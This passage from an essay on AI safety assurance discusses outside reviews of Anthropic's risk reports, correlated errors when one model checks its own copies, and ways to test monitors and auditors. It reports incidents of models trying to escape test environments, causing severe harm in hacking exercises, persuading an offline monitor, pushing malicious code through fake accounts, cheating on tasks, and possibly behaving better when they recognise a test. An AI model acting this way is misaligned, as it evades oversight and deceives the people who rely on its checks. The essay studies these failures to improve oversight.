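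Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find weak reasoning in it but had little chance of finding evidence that Anthropic itself had not collected. METR had much more access for its November review of a different section, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

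METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers who lack METR's access have to rely on its judgment, just as they previously had to rely on Anthropic's.

### When the researchers are copies of one model

AI companies increasingly use AI agents for safety research, which makes shared errors more likely. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, published in May 2026, argues that such agents may share errors that reviewers do not recognise. Unlike people, who come to a problem with different training and habits, copies of one model have the same training. If one copy accepts a bad argument, the others may well accept it too.

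Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a blind spot that makes half of its research results flawed, and that without the blind spot only 2% would be flawed. Before anyone checks, the chance that a given result is flawed is 6.8%. If a reviewer finds a flaw in one random result, the chance that the model has the blind spot rises to 74%, and the chance that the next result is flawed rises to 37%. If 100 people had the same average error rate and made unrelated errors, a flaw in one person's work would leave the estimate for the others at 6.8%.

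Clean results should be as informative as a discovered flaw, but only if reviewers can recognise flaws. If ten randomly chosen results are in fact sound, the chance of a blind spot falls from 10% to about 0.01%. If reviewers recognise only one flaw in 20, ten results that pass review lower the chance only to 8%, while one discovered flaw would still raise it from 10% to 74%. When errors are hard to recognise, a discovered flaw should therefore count heavily and a run of approvals should count for little.

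Anthropic already uses Claude models to check Claude models. Claude carried out the second stage of the wider search for incidents, Opus 4.8 is the offline monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded, and the August risk report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. These checks cost little to run and can cover millions of transcripts, but they shouldn't count as independent reviews.

### What different remedies reveal

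Scoring people's judgments against what happens is the most direct test of calibration, but it requires claims that can turn out wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Even a precise estimate of catastrophic risk is almost impossible to score. If one team puts the yearly risk at 1% and another at 5%, a year without a catastrophe favours the first team's estimate by only 1.04 to 1. Reaching 3 to 1 would take about 27 such years.

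Teams can make smaller predictions instead, such as the chance that an outsider will find an unsealed test environment within six months. They also have to say in advance what will count. In July Anthropic suggested, cautiously, that more advanced models might respond more appropriately when they reached real systems. It later ran simulations based on the incidents, with these results:

| Model | Runs with severe harm in a hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment |
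|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models did better than the older Opus 4.7 on one measure and worse on the other. Anthropic warns against using the figures to rank the models precisely. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have called the July suggestion either right or wrong.

Planting known flaws lets a team measure its catch rate without waiting for real incidents. Anthropic did something close to this when it ran its monitors on the known incidents. The offline monitor's result is more informative because the company meant that monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage and did not build it around these incidents. Anthropic's new blocking monitors catch the same behaviour reliably, but engineers designed them after seeing it, so that result is weaker evidence of how well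 they would catch other behaviour.

A company could test its auditors in a similar way. Anthropic has trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to cheat on tasks. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. Auditors could try to pick out the variant without being told which model was which, and the share of ordinary models they flagged would be their false alarm rate. As with any planted flaw, a good score would not prove that the auditors catch most flaws that arise naturally.

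Tests with planted flaws should cover every step through the final decision. When automated monitors flagged problems in Anthropic's training environments, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. A test that scored only the monitors would have counted those warnings as catches. Wentworth and Lorell also wrongly dismissed the counterexamples to their theorem as false alarms.

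Paying people for the errors they find, as the AI 2027 team did, brings in critics who don't share the team's assumptions. But it reveals individual flaws, not how many remain, and if nobody claims a reward, that means little unless capable people have spent time looking. Critics also need access to the evidence. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on its analysis, but a reward would do little to help outsiders check the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

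Independent replication is the best way to expose a flaw in a shared procedure, provided that the second team uses a different one. Four companies that hire Irregular are not replicating one another's tests. AISI's test of Mythos 5 was much closer to a replication because it used a different setup, and it soon undermined Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. If they behaved better because they recognised the test, good results in later tests are much weaker evidence of how the models behave elsewhere.

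If a published correction is specific enough, readers can trace what depended on the error. Anthropic's September correction identified the bad inference, so readers can look for other findings that relied on a model's unverified claims. They could not do this with Irregular's statement that there were no "current open issues", quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

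### Harshness and leniency

Severe penalties for mistakes can encourage people to hide them. Suppose a team finds a flaw in its own work that outsiders have a 25% chance of discovering. If the team would lose as much trust by reporting the flaw as by having someone else expose it, it would lose only a quarter as much on average by keeping quiet. The team is better off reporting the flaw only if it would lose more than four times as much trust by being exposed.

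Companies seem to differ in how readily they disclose incidents. Anthropic published its first three within ten days of starting to look, though it started only after OpenAI's disclosure. Google confirmed the Gemini incidents after The Wall Street Journal reported them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz thought moderately better of Anthropic after reading the August report because the company had disclosed its mistakes. That reaction rewards the disclosure that outsiders need, and it fits the finding that scientists who report their own errors lose few citations.

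Leniency is also risky, because a team can be open about a failed check and still have nothing to replace it with. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled some things better, including a letter to Congress that blamed the incidents on the misconfiguration and that the company later walked back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reads his reply as implying that the right rate of error is not zero. That is true of any organisation that has to act quickly. But a team's safety argument has to allow for the errors the team actually makes, and forgiving those errors does not raise the catch rate that METR doubted.

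The two objections conflict less if people judge the team and the assurance separately. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless" approach to incidents, in which staff look for causes and fixes rather than culprits. An organization can take this approach and still stop counting a failed check as support for an assurance, whoever reported the failure. A team that reports its own flaw can keep its standing and still have to repeat the test before a release.

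This separation is easier for individuals than for companies. A company may want to hide a flaw even if no one would blame it, because repeating a test could delay a valuable product. Outside evaluators with good access can reduce that temptation by making discovery more likely. If they raise the chance of discovery from 25% to 80%, disclosure becomes the better choice when exposure would harm the company more than 1.25 times as much as disclosure, rather than more than four times as much. Preparing for an outside check can also reveal errors before the check begins. Anthropic found the transcripts that its July search had missed, and with them the fourth incident, while gathering material to share with METR.
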